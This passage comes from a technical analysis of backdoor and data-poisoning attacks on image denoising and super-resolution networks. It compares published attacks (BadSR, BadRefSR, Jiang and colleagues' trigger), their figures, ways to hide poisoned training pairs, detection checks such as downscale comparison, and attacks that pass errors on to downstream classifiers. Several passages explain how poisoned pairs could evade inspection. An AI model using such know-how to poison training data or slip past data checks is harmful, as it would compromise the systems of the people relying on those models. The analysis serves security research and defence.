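w_i = 2 · exp(r_i/T) / ( exp(r_c/T) + exp(r_b/T) ),

where a higher temperature T makes the weights more equal. Suppose the clean loss stays the same while the backdoor loss halves, so that the ratios are 1 and 0.5. With T = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used, the weights are 1.12 for the clean task and 0.88 for the backdoor.

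As long as neither loss rises, both weights stay between about 0.76 and 1.24 at this temperature. The method also doesn't account for the size of the losses, so a task with a much larger loss can still dominate. Developers therefore have to balance the magnitudes beforehand, as the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) notes.

### Weighting methods in Jiang and colleagues' tests

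This table shows the clean SSIM of the denoising networks with the optimised trigger, the universal perturbation that Jiang and colleagues computed from the target picture:

| Network | No backdoor | Fixed 0.9 and 0.1 | Uncertainty | Dynamic average | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.894 |
| SCUNet | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.875 |
| MPRNet | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.872 | 0.915 |
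| MIRNet | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.906 |
| ESRGAN | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.909 |

Jiang and colleagues introduced the three dynamic methods because they expected that simply adding the losses would favour one task. However, the fixed weights gave the best clean score on four of the five networks. They also reliably produced the bug picture, with an SSIM between 0.987 and 0.998. Projection matched the bug picture slightly better on all five networks, raising SSIM by 0.002 to 0.011.

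The same pattern appears across all seven triggers. Of the 35 combinations of network and trigger, fixed weights gave a higher clean score than projection in 22 and a higher clean score than dynamic weight averaging in 29. The second result makes sense because dynamic weight averaging stays close to equal weights, while the fixed weights favour clean images nine to one. The small differences in the table mean little with only eight test images, but there is no sign that clean quality requires a dynamic method.

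Fixed weights worked less well in super-resolution. On DPIR, clean SSIM fell from 0.838 without a backdoor to 0.792 with either the optimised trigger or Gaussian noise.

Jiang and colleagues also say the dynamic methods converge faster, meaning that training needs fewer passes through the data. But projection made each pass 22% to 31% longer on four networks and 8% shorter on MIRNet. On ESRGAN a pass took 71.9 seconds instead of 54.7, so projection saves time there only if it cuts the number of passes by at least about a quarter. Jiang and colleagues call these time differences negligible.

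### Clean quality with BadSR

BadSR replaces each HR image in a poisoned pair with a slightly altered version of itself. Guo and colleagues used these same altered images with seven triggers and measured clean quality on three test sets. These are the results for ESRGAN on Set14:

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.56 | 0.741 | – |
| BadSR | 26.43 | 0.739 | 3% |
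| Blend | 26.38 | 0.734 | 4% |
| Warp | 26.29 | 0.730 | 6% |
| Colour | 26.24 | 0.729 | 8% |
| Patch | 26.12 | 0.722 | 11% |
| Reflection | 25.43 | 0.704 | 30% |
| Universal perturbation | 25.17 | 0.710 | 38% |

The last column treats the average PSNR as the PSNR of a single image, so a drop of D decibels multiplies the squared error by 10^(D/10). BadSR's drop of 0.13 dB gives a factor of 1.03, and the 1.39 dB drop for Jiang and colleagues' trigger, the universal perturbation, gives 1.38. If the added error is independent of the existing error, the backdoor changes a typical pixel by about 2 levels with BadSR and about 7 with the universal perturbation.

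Across five networks and three test sets, BadSR lowered PSNR by 0.05 to 0.19 dB. It had the highest PSNR of the seven triggers in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the highest SSIM in 13. The universal perturbation had the lowest PSNR in 14 comparisons and the second-lowest SSIM in all 15, above the reflection trigger.

The losses are surprisingly uniform across five networks with very different designs. On DIV2K, the universal perturbation lowered the PSNR by 1.29 or 1.30 dB on every network, and the reflection lowered it by 1.13 or 1.14 dB. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, however, the loss from a single trigger varied widely between networks. It is also hard to explain why LIIF, with 5% of the pairs poisoned at random, had a clean SSIM of 0.853, well above the 0.822 that Guo and colleagues report for the network without poisoning. Repeated training runs would show how reliable differences of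 this size are.

### Why the papers disagree

Jiang and colleagues found that the universal perturbation generally preserves clean quality best, and Guo and colleagues found it among the worst. This isn't a dispute between rival groups, since Jiang is also an author of the BadSR paper. In each paper, the newly proposed trigger comes out ahead. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
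|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Trains the network | Supplies poisoned data |
| Desired output for a triggered image | One unrelated picture | A slightly altered version of the correct image |
| PSNR between poisoned and original HR images | 5.25 dB | 28.97 dB |
| Training images | BSD100 | DIV2K |
| Measures of clean quality | SSIM | PSNR and SSIM |
| Untampered ESRGAN on Set14, SSIM | 0.865 | 0.741 |

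The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, because the universal perturbation also ranks low by SSIM in Guo and colleagues' tests. It lowered SSIM by at most 0.032 there, less than the 0.046 drop for DPIR in Jiang and colleagues' super-resolution test with fixed weights. The papers differ more in how well the other triggers did. The patch lowered SSIM by 0.106 in that DPIR test, but never by more than 0.020 in Guo and colleagues' tests.

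The poisoned HR images probably account for much of this. If a network fails to detect the trigger, it treats the poisoned pairs as ordinary ones. With a squared-error loss and 10% poisoning, its best output, even for a clean image, is then a mixture of 90% correct image and 10% poisoned image. A BadSR image differs from the original by about 9 levels at a typical pixel, so the mixture is off by only 0.9. An unrelated picture would differ by about 139 levels, so the mixture would be off by 14 and show a visible ghost of that picture.

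This doesn't explain why the universal perturbation did worse than a plain patch. The reason may be that the attacker no longer controlled training, but Jiang and colleagues' fixed weights correspond to a poisoning rate of 10%, the rate Guo and colleagues chose for BadSR, and the trigger did well with those weights in denoising. It may also be that a perturbation computed on a substitute model works poorly on the victim's network. Guo and colleagues used a substitute from ESRGAN for their own trigger. If they used it for the universal perturbation too, ESRGAN should have lost less than the other networks, but on Set14 it lost as much as SwinIR.

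A mismatch between the trigger and the poisoned images seems more likely. Jiang and colleagues designed their trigger to push the output towards a complete target picture. BadSR's poisoned images train the network to return something close to the original photograph, so training would have to undo that push, which might disturb weights that clean images also use. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would take four training runs per network, combining each paper's trigger with each paper's poisoned images and keeping everything else the same.

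### What a user could notice

A user can measure a model's PSNR by running it on shrunken copies of sharp photographs, but needs a baseline to judge the score. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Set14, the five untampered networks ranged from 26.56 dB for ESRGAN to 28.13 dB for SwinIR. Backdooring SwinIR with the universal perturbation lowered its score by 1.39 dB to 26.74 dB, still above clean ESRGAN's. A user without a clean SwinIR for comparison would have no reason to suspect the backdoor. Published scores for the same design help only if the training data and test procedure match.

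A user who knows how the small images were made can check a model's output without a clean model or sharp originals, by shrinking the output in the same way and comparing it with the input. A colour cast or a large ghost would show up as a difference, but shrinking would remove most invented fine texture.

Even with a clean model for comparison, an average score can hide local damage, because PSNR does not depend on where the errors are. BadSR's drop in PSNR on ESRGAN corresponds to an increase of about 4.4 in mean squared error. If all of that increase were in one 16 by 16 pixel block of a 512 by 512 image, the error there would be about 67 levels. An average over Set14 could also hide a drop of 1.8 dB on one image if the other thirteen were unaffected.

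Damage to the output on clean images can also go unnoticed if the test images resemble the training data. *BadRefSR* reports PSNR on clean images for MASA-SR, a reference-based super-resolution network, after training with 20% of the pairs poisoned. With a warp as the trigger, PSNR on CUFED5 fell from 25.85 to 24.81 dB, which a user might accept. It fell from 29.10 to 15.38 dB on Manga109, a set of comic-book pages, and from 25.43 to 18.57 dB on photographs of buildings. The drop was smallest on CUFED5 because the network had been trained on images from the same CUFED collection.

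PSNR and SSIM can also move in opposite directions. On the same photographs of buildings, backdooring another network, TTSR, with a photo-filter trigger lowered its PSNR from 31.64 to 28.96 dB but raised its SSIM from 0.901 to 0.933. This could happen if overall brightness or contrast changed slightly while the fine structure improved. A user who looked only at SSIM, the measure that Jiang and colleagues report, would conclude that the backdoored network was better.

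Averaging the errors across images instead of across pixels would expose some damage that these scores miss. For, say, 100 crops of the same size, the user subtracts the correct image from the output and averages the differences at each pixel position. Unrelated errors of 12 levels shrink to about 1.2, while a ghost that adds 3 levels at the same place in every output stays at 3. This test requires sharp originals but no clean model, and it can't find damage that moves with the content of the photograph.

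## Hiding the poisoned training pairs

When an attacker only supplies data, the user can inspect the training pairs as well as the finished model. The user may find the trigger in the pairs or notice the label, which is the output the attacker wants the network to learn. The label on a poisoned image in a digit classifier is only a wrong number in a file, but in super-resolution it is an HR image that anyone can open and look at.

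Poisoned pairs are especially easy to detect when they all share a fixed target. *BadRefSR* poisons up to 40% of 11,871 training pairs and gives every poisoned pair the same HR image. At a rate of 20%, that image appears about 2,370 times, so a program that looks for duplicate files would find it.

Wrong labels can also reveal an attack on a classifier. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabelled images with triggers among 50,000 training images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ranked the whole set by its loss, which is higher when the classifier gives an image's label a lower probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

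The same ranking should work even better against a fixed target in super-resolution. On the DIV2K photographs, an unpoisoned 4x network typically reaches a PSNR of about 29 dB against the correct high-resolution image. The bug picture that Jiang and colleagues used as a target has a PSNR of 5.25 dB against the originals, so its squared error is more than 200 times as large.

### Clean-label attacks on classifiers

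A clean-label attack avoids wrong labels by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* calls the ordinary kind, which uses wrong labels, dirty-label. Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images hardly works. When Turner and colleagues did this to a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird by its shape and feathers, so it can classify the poisoned images correctly without learning the trigger.

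Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to recognise. They used a separate classifier to compute an adversarial perturbation for each image, applied it, then added the trigger and kept the correct label. The perturbation changed a typical pixel value by at most about 5 levels. With 75 such images in the training set, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The network's loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, so the network was evidently relying on the trigger to classify them.

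Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. They took an image t from the target class and a triggered image s from another class, and searched for a poisoned image z that solves

minimise ‖φ(z) − φ(s)‖² while every pixel of z stays within 16 levels of t.

Here φ stands for an image's features, which are its activations in an intermediate layer of a network. The result, z, looks like t and has t's correct label, but its features resemble those of a triggered image. When the victim trains on z, the network also learns to put triggered images in the target class. In one experiment, a trigger covering less than 2% of the image lowered accuracy from 98% to 40%.

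That attack assumes the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that it fails on networks trained from scratch. Its own attack adjusts the poisoned images so that training on them changes the weights in the same direction as teaching the backdoor would. It poisons the images with the largest gradients, because these influence training most. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 gave an ASR of 85%, and poisoning 0.1% gave 25%.

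*HalluProbe* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as generally weaker than dirty-label ones but harder to notice. The gap in strength may be closing for classifiers, since *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an ASR of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with only 20 poisoned images, each changed by at most 10 levels per pixel.

### Why these methods need classes

Clean-label attacks work because thousands of different images share one label. An attacker who wants the answer "bird" can use the many training pictures for which "bird" is correct. A super-resolution set has no such pictures, because each HR image is the correct answer to only one LR image and none is the answer the attacker wants for all the other LR images.

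If an attacker adds a trigger to the LR image of a street but leaves the HR image unchanged, the network learns to restore the street and ignore the trigger. Sun and colleagues' crowd-counting models learned to ignore rain in much the same way, from rainy photographs with correct labels. Making the street harder to restore doesn't help the attacker, because the network can't use a trigger shared by all poisoned pairs to predict HR images that differ from pair to pair.

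Some regression attacks work with unchanged labels. Yu and colleagues' quality-score attack was one, but its trigger was a perturbation that already shifted the scores of a clean model. To teach a super-resolution network a new response, the attacker has to change the label, which is the HR image, at least slightly. BadSR changes every poisoned label and relies on people not noticing, so it isn't a clean-label attack in the strict sense.

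### How BadSR builds a poisoned pair

Guo and colleagues apply the same kind of search as Saha and colleagues, but to the label instead of the input. For an original HR image y and a target picture y_T, they look for an altered HR image y_p that solves

minimise ‖φ(y_p) − φ(y_T)‖² while ‖y_p − y‖₂ ≤ ε.

The features φ come from a substitute model, ESRGAN's generator network. The altered image should look like the original photograph to a person, but a network should compute features for it that resemble the target picture's.

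The published limit is ε = 0.05, but the researchers can't have applied it quite as the formula states. If 0.05 limited the total change to a 128 by 128 patch with pixel values from 0 to 1, the altered patch would have a PSNR of at least 72 dB relative to the original, but the reported figure is 28.97 dB. A limit of 0.05 on each pixel, or about 13 levels out of 255, fits the results much better.

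The LR image gets a separate trigger δ. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximise

λ₀ · ‖F(x + δ) − y‖₂ − λ₁ · LPIPS(x, x + δ) − λ₂ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − τ),

where F is the substitute super-resolution model. The first term rewards a large restoration error, the second penalises visible changes to the LR image, and the third penalises triggers larger than a threshold τ. The target picture does not appear in this formula. The trigger only has to disturb restoration, and the network learns from the altered HR images what to return when it detects that disturbance.

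The published search handles one LR image at a time, so each image gets its own trigger. The search takes 70.67 seconds per image on an Nvidia A800 graphics card, and altering the HR image takes another 17.61 seconds, so a thousand poisoned pairs take about a day. The formula also uses the correct HR image y, which an attacker who wants to trigger the finished model on a new LR image may not have. A clean model's output could be used instead, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

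Finally, the attacker chooses which pairs to poison. For each candidate pair p, Guo and colleagues measure g_p, the size of the gradient that the poisoned pair produces in the model, and look for a set S that maximises

Σ g_p − λ · |S|,

where |S| is the number of pairs. They use a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate sets over many rounds. If the gradients come from one fixed model, this seems unnecessary, because each pair adds g_p − λ to the total whatever else is in the set. Sorting the pairs by gradient and taking the top ones would give the exact answer, and Souri and colleagues selected their images in just this way.

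### Success rates and the recognition network

Guo and colleagues trained five networks with 10% of the DIV2K pairs poisoned. All seven triggers again came with BadSR's altered HR images, so the comparison concerns the triggers and not the labels. These are the success rates on DIV2K test images:

| Network | BadSR | Patch | Blend | Reflection | Universal perturbation | Colour | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
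| EDSR | 87.8% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 80.7% | 75.5% | 70.3% | 65.3% |
| RCAN | 88.3% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 72.9% | 60.1% |
| ESRGAN | 87.9% | 83.5% | 82.7% | 78.8% | 72.9% | 68.7% | 55.6% |
| SwinIR | 80.9% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 70.4% | 65.4% | 50.9% |
| LIIF | 85.7% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% | 67.4% | 52.7% |

When two more test sets are included, BadSR's trigger had the highest rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, but its average lead over a plain patch was only 1.7 points. The lead was largest, at 3.3 to 4.3 points, on ESRGAN, the design that the attacker's substitute model came from. On the other four networks, it averaged 1.1 points.

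A lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one trigger works better, because the recognition network used to score the outputs classified only 92.42% of its own test images correctly. If two triggers both put the target's features into 95% of outputs, but the network detected 90% of one trigger's successes and 92% of the other's, their reported success rates would be 85.5% and 87.4%. The warp's deficit of 22 to 33 points is too large to be explained by such a difference in detection.

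The untampered networks score 0.00% in every row of the published results, which suggests few false alarms, but these scores are listed under the trigger type "None", so the inputs probably carried no trigger. A clean network's output on triggered images would be a more useful control, because BadSR's trigger disturbs even a clean network. The patch trigger's high success rates suggest that the attack works mainly because of the altered labels, since a clean network should only enlarge the patch.

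Choosing the pairs by gradient helps most when there are few of them. These results are for LIIF on DIV2K:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, selected pairs | ASR, random pairs | Clean SSIM, selected | Clean SSIM, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4% | 50.4% | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| 10% | 85.7% | 80.1% | 0.812 | 0.823 |
| 20% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| 30% | 91.9% | 90.2% | 0.764 | 0.772 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, selecting which pairs to poison adds 5.6 points. Judging by the results for randomly chosen pairs, an attacker who didn't select would need to poison about 17% of the pairs for the same effect. Clean quality is slightly worse with selection at every rate, which makes sense if the selected pairs have more influence on the weights.

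With random pairs, BadSR's optimised trigger reached 80.1%, compared with 84.7% for the patch and 83.3% for the blend on the same network, test set and poisoning rate. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they selected pairs for the rival triggers. If they didn't, both simple triggers beat the optimised one when none of them uses selection, and BadSR's lead on LIIF comes entirely from selection. Running the patch with and without selection would settle this.

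### How visible the altered HR images are

Guo and colleagues describe the altered HR images as almost identical to the originals. They support this with sample pictures and with the following scores:

| Attack | PSNR to the original HR images | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' fixed picture | 5.25 dB | 0.100 |
| BadSR | 28.97 dB | 0.690 |

The improvement is very large, but the fixed picture is a very weak baseline, because Jiang and colleagues' attacker never has to show the high-resolution images to anyone.

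On DIV2K, ordinary super-resolution networks produce outputs with a PSNR of 28.7 to 30.1 dB, about as far from the originals as BadSR's altered images. But the networks' outputs have an SSIM of 0.82 to 0.86, well above the 0.690 of BadSR's images. BadSR's alteration therefore disturbs fine local structure more than ordinary super-resolution does, as visible grain or a faint texture would. Grain of this strength should show in smooth areas such as sky or skin.

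*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of backdoors in networks that label every pixel of an image, sets a stricter standard. Its new attacks all keep the PSNR of poisoned images above 35 dB and the SSIM above 0.98. It describes earlier attacks with a PSNR below 30 dB as only a limited improvement in stealth, and the best of these reaches 28.45 dB, close to BadSR's PSNR.

BadSR's altered images would probably pass a quick look through a folder of thousands, because someone inspecting the data doesn't have the original photographs to compare and may take the grain for camera noise. Passing a quick look is a weaker claim than near-invisibility, and the paper doesn't test it with human viewers.

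Ranking training examples by loss, as Turner and colleagues did, would also work poorly. If a clean network's error on a DIV2K patch is unrelated to BadSR's alteration, the alteration roughly doubles the squared error, which lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. PSNR varies by more than that between ordinary photographs. A clean EDSR scored 30.5 dB on one standard test set and 27.0 dB on another.

Guo and colleagues also tried larger limits on the change to the HR image, again with LIIF:

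| Limit | PSNR of altered HR images | SSIM | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28.97 dB | 0.690 | 85.7% |
| 0.10 | 24.12 dB | 0.499 | 87.8% |
| 0.15 | 21.53 dB | 0.400 | 88.6% |
| 0.20 | 19.83 dB | 0.341 | 88.9% |

A limit four times as large adds only 3.2 points, so BadSR may not need changes as large as 0.05. A limit of 0.02 per pixel would guarantee a PSNR of about 34 dB, close to the stricter standard, but the published tests go no lower than 0.05. Testing a limit of zero would also show the success rate measured with the recogniser when the labels contain nothing of the target.

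Making the HR images inconspicuous limits what the attack can do. The network learns to produce these images, so a perfectly trained backdoor would return a picture within about 13 levels of the correct one at every pixel. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that BadSR generates pictures with only some features of the target image. An ASR of 88% therefore doesn't mean that 88% of the outputs look like the target to a person. In the terms used for other regression attacks, BadSR has a relative target, the correct photograph plus a faint change. The attack matters mainly because that change can mislead a downstream model.

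### A trigger in the reference image

BadRefSR hides the trigger instead of the label. The attacker adds the trigger to the reference image, a sharp picture from which the network takes texture. The attacker leaves the LR image unchanged and replaces the HR image with one fixed photograph containing letters, buildings and plants. The victim then trains on the data as usual.

The reference image is a good place to hide the trigger because it normally differs from the low-resolution image in brightness, colour and viewpoint, so a slightly odd reference doesn't look wrong. Users also tend to look at the output rather than the reference. But the replaced high-resolution images are still as conspicuous as in any other attack with a fixed target.

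*BadRefSR* tested six triggers on two networks with a poisoning rate of 20%. The table shows how close the output came to the attacker's photograph on CUFED5, a test set with separate reference images:

| Trigger | MASA-SR, PSNR (dB) | MASA-SR, SSIM | TTSR, PSNR (dB) | TTSR, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 22.40 | 0.698 | 13.35 | 0.104 |
| Blend | 27.76 | 0.895 | 13.35 | 0.104 |
| Photo filter | 30.76 | 0.955 | 13.06 | 0.088 |
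| Colour shift | 9.35 | 0.064 | 13.00 | 0.090 |
| Warp | 29.96 | 0.944 | 14.80 | 0.172 |
| Reflection | 28.20 | 0.891 | 16.30 | 0.400 |

On MASA-SR, four triggers reproduce the photograph well, and the patch reproduces it roughly. The filter works best and reduces clean quality the least, by 0.83 dB. The patch may be weaker because these networks copy from parts of the reference that resemble the LR image, and a small white square in one corner seldom does. A filter or a warp changes every part of the reference, including the parts the network copies.

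The colour shift failed completely. *BadRefSR* suggests this is because MASA-SR's data augmentation randomly changes the brightness, colour and contrast of training images, so a uniform colour shift carries little information. Turner and colleagues saw something similar with classifiers, where random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner useless until the researchers copied it to all four corners.

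The paper reports that the attack generally works better on MASA-SR than on TTSR, but this understates the difference. TTSR's SSIM of about 0.1 means its output has almost nothing in common with the target. A blank rectangle in the target's average shade would also score about 13 dB if the target's pixels had a standard deviation of 57 levels, which is ordinary contrast for a photograph. Only the reflection produced a partial likeness. The poisoning also lowered TTSR's PSNR on clean CUFED5 images by 1.7 to 2.6 dB, without planting a usable backdoor.

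According to Dai and Jiang, TTSR resists adversarial perturbations because it shrinks the reference first. That might explain why a trigger made of fine detail failed, but a colour shift and a photo filter both survive shrinking, and they failed too. The individual scores also call for some caution, because the patch and the blend have identical scores on TTSR, and the blend has the same scores again on a different test set.

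The poisoning-rate experiments tested MASA-SR at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Higher rates brought the triggered output closer to the target but lowered output quality on clean inputs. The paper describes 10% as enough to plant the backdoor, although some inputs with the reflection trigger still didn't produce the target at the lower rates. The colour shift stopped improving above 20%.

### Comparing each HR image with its LR partner

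Both attacks leave a trace in the training pairs. A user could look for it by shrinking each HR image and comparing the result with its LR partner, as described above for a model's outputs. Neither paper reports this test, so the rest of this analysis is inference from the published figures.

The check should work best when the shrinking method is known. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that makes all its LR images by bicubic shrinking by a factor of 4. If the user shrinks the high-resolution image of a clean pair in the same way, the result should differ from the LR image only by rounding errors, which would give a PSNR of about 59 dB.

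A competition in 2021 already applied a similar measure to the outputs of super-resolution networks. According to *Noise Conditional Flow Model for Learning the Super-Resolution Space* (2021), an entry could win only if its outputs, once shrunk again, matched the LR images to more than 45 dB. That corresponds to a typical error of 1.4 levels and would make a sensible threshold for training pairs. The poisoned pairs might score as follows:

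| What the attacker changed | Likely PSNR after shrinking |
|---|---|
| HR image replaced by Jiang and colleagues' bug picture | 5 to 8 dB |
| 3 by 3 patch on a 32 by 32 LR image, changing each pixel by 100 levels | 29 dB |
| BadSR's HR change, if it is smooth | 29 dB |
| BadSR's HR change, if it is random grain | 41 dB |

An unrelated HR picture fails this check by a wide margin because its broad areas of light and dark differ from the photograph's, and shrinking preserves those differences. The 8 dB estimate assumes that shrinking removes half the squared error. BadRefSR's fixed photograph should fail for the same reason, even though its trigger is in the reference, which the check doesn't examine.

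BadSR's change is harder to detect. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces independent grain by a factor of 4, from 9 levels to about 2.3. The match is still below the threshold, but only by 4 dB. The trigger in the LR image adds to the mismatch. Guo and colleagues state a budget of 1.0 for the trigger without giving a unit. If this is the total change to a 32 by 32 patch with pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical pixel changes by 4.6 levels and the pair matches to no more than about 35 dB. BadSR's pairs should then fail too, although a threshold of 30 dB would miss them.

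An even simpler precaution is to discard the supplied LR images and make new ones from the HR images, which removes any trigger the attacker added to the LR images. BadSR therefore threatens only users who accept ready-made pairs, and someone training on bicubic data has little reason to accept them.

Both precautions depend on the shrinking method. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that some scaling algorithms use certain pixels much more than others. If a program keeps only one pixel from each 4 by 4 block, an attacker can decide what the small version shows by changing just those pixels, a sixteenth of the image. An unrelated HR picture could then pass the comparison, or a new LR image could contain a trigger. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before shrinking, completely removed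 the form of the threat it studied.

Training pairs are harder to check when they come from real photographs. Developers who want a network to handle real camera images often don't know how the small images were produced, and *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) makes unknown degradation part of the task. Some training sets pair photographs of the same scene taken at different zoom settings. *Enhanced Super-Resolution Training via Mimicked Alignment for Real-World Scenes* (2024) notes that such pairs remain visibly misaligned even after software alignment.

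In camera data, misalignment produces large errors even in honest pairs. If the LR image is one pixel out of place and 5% of its pixels lie along edges with a contrast of 100 levels, the PSNR falls to about 21 dB. The user would have to lower the threshold below that, and both versions of BadSR's change in the table would then pass, though an unrelated picture would still fail. The user can't make new LR images either, because the camera's own LR images are the reason for using the set. BadSR is therefore most plausible for camera data, but Guo and colleagues tested it on artificially shrunk photographs.

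An attacker who expects the comparison can also design the poisoned pairs to pass it. A 128 by 128 HR patch has 49,152 values, and its LR version has 3,072. If the HR patch must match the LR version after shrinking, the attacker still has 46,080 independent ways to change the HR patch, ignoring rounding and the limits on pixel values. This freedom doesn't help an attacker who uses a fixed target, because one picture can't shrink to thousands of different LR images.

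With BadSR, the attacker would need an HR change that shrinks to exactly the trigger, so the HR image would contain an enlarged copy of it. Hiding the poisoned pair is easier with a reference-based network, where the attacker could put the trigger in the reference, leave the LR image alone, and change the HR image only in fine detail that shrinking removes. Such a pair would pass the comparison, and a new LR image made by shrinking the HR image would be identical to the old one. Neither paper tried this combination, so it is unclear whether a network would learn a useful backdoor from such fine detail alone.

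## Errors passed on to classifiers and detectors

A person may not mind the faint change that a BadSR network adds to a photograph, but many restored images go straight to a classifier or an object detector. An attacker can cause errors in that downstream model without tampering with it or its training. The attacker only has to push the restored image across a class boundary, which is much easier than turning it into a chosen picture.

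### From a noisy photograph to a wrong label

Jiang and colleagues attacked classifiers through a denoiser. They computed a universal perturbation u that fools a classifier. Then they trained the denoiser to return the noise-free image y for an ordinary noisy photograph and y + u for a noisy photograph with the trigger.

If a noisy picture of a dog contains the trigger, the backdoored denoiser removes the noise and adds u. The output looks to the user like a clean picture of a dog, but the classifier may label it "cat". Without the trigger, the denoiser returns y and the classifier labels it "dog".

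A faint pattern can change the label because a classifier combines evidence from many pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.00005 or −0.00005, and the sum is the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat". Changing every value by 4 levels in the direction that favours "cat" lowers the sum by about 30. Changing every value by 4 levels in random directions typically changes the sum by less than 0.1. Both altered images have the same PSNR relative to the original, about 36 dB, so this measure of image quality doesn't distinguish them. A real classifier is more complicated, but it behaves somewhat like this over small changes.

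The output y + u is an easy relative target, because the denoiser adds the same pattern to every photograph.

In *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory fine-tuned the super-resolution network SwinIR on high-resolution images that all contained one universal perturbation, with no trigger. The network learned to add the perturbation to its outputs, and a downstream classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 62%. When they computed a separate perturbation for each image, the network didn't learn to produce them. They considered both attempts failures, the first because accuracy fell in every class and a user would notice. A trigger avoids that problem because the network adds the perturbation only when the trigger is present.

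### Transfer to other classifiers

The attacker in Jiang and colleagues' tests doesn't know which classifier the user will run. They computed u on ResNet152, a substitute model, and tested the attack on three other classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ranges in this table cover the five denoisers:

| Downstream classifier | Accuracy, clean denoisers | Accuracy, backdoored denoisers | ASR |
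|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.2–72.1% | 69.8–71.6% | 72.5–72.8% |
| VGG19 | 64.4–65.3% | 63.4–65.4% | 80.7–85.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 64.2–65.7% | 62.9–65.2% | 74.7–75.6% |

The accuracy columns are for photographs without the trigger. Planting the backdoor lowered this accuracy by at most 1.4 points and in a few cases raised it slightly. A user who tested the whole pipeline on such photographs would have little reason to suspect the denoiser.

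The success rates hardly depend on the denoiser. For ResNet50, they differ by only 0.3 points across five quite different designs. This suggests that all five learned to add the pattern about equally well, and that the result depends mainly on how sensitive the classifier is to it. Adding u directly to the noise-free images would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't give the limit on the size of u or a quality score for the triggered outputs, so its only evidence that they look normal is sample pictures.

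In this version, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives. Any change of label counts as a success, so the results show that the attacker can disrupt a classifier on demand, but not that the attacker can reliably make it label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

### Images the classifier already got wrong

These classifiers mislabel roughly three photographs in ten even without an attack, so the meaning of a 72% success rate depends on how the researchers count those photographs. Jiang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as

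C( F(X_b) ) ≠ C( Y_n ),

where F(X_b) is the denoised version of a triggered photograph, Y_n is the noise-free image, and C is the label the classifier gives. The formula compares two predictions and doesn't mention the true label. If the classifier calls a noise-free wolf a "husky" and still calls it a "husky" after the attack, the attack has failed. If the label changes to "fox", the attack has succeeded, although the classifier was wrong from the start.

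The paper doesn't say whether its tests follow this formula exactly, exclude images that were already misclassified, or count every wrong label. It also gives no base rate, meaning the share of trigger-free photographs whose label changes because the denoised image differs slightly from the noise-free one.

The attack looks strong against an ordinary classifier, however its success was measured. ResNet50, classifying the output of the backdoored DPIR denoiser, had a clean accuracy of 71.5% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.5%. If ASR counts every wrong label, accuracy on triggered photographs was 27.5%. If ASR covers only photographs that were classified correctly before the attack, accuracy was about 20%, assuming the others stayed wrong. If the test follows the formula, at most 27.5% of the labels stayed the same, so accuracy can't be much higher than 27.5% unless the attack corrected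 many mistakes.

The counting matters much more for the defence that the researchers tried, adversarial training. This means training a classifier on correctly labelled images that contain harmful perturbations, so that it learns to resist them. Training with perturbations of up to 4 levels out of 255 reduced the ASR to between 35.9% and 46.2%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 2.8 points. The researchers conclude that the defence helps but doesn't fully stop the attack.

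Taking 2.8 points off the clean accuracy of ResNet50 behind DPIR gives the following estimates:

| ResNet50 behind backdoored DPIR | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the trigger | 71.5% | about 69% |
| Reported ASR | 72.5% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy with the trigger, if every wrong label counts | 27.5% | 61% |
| Accuracy with the trigger, if only previously correct images count | about 20% | about 42% |

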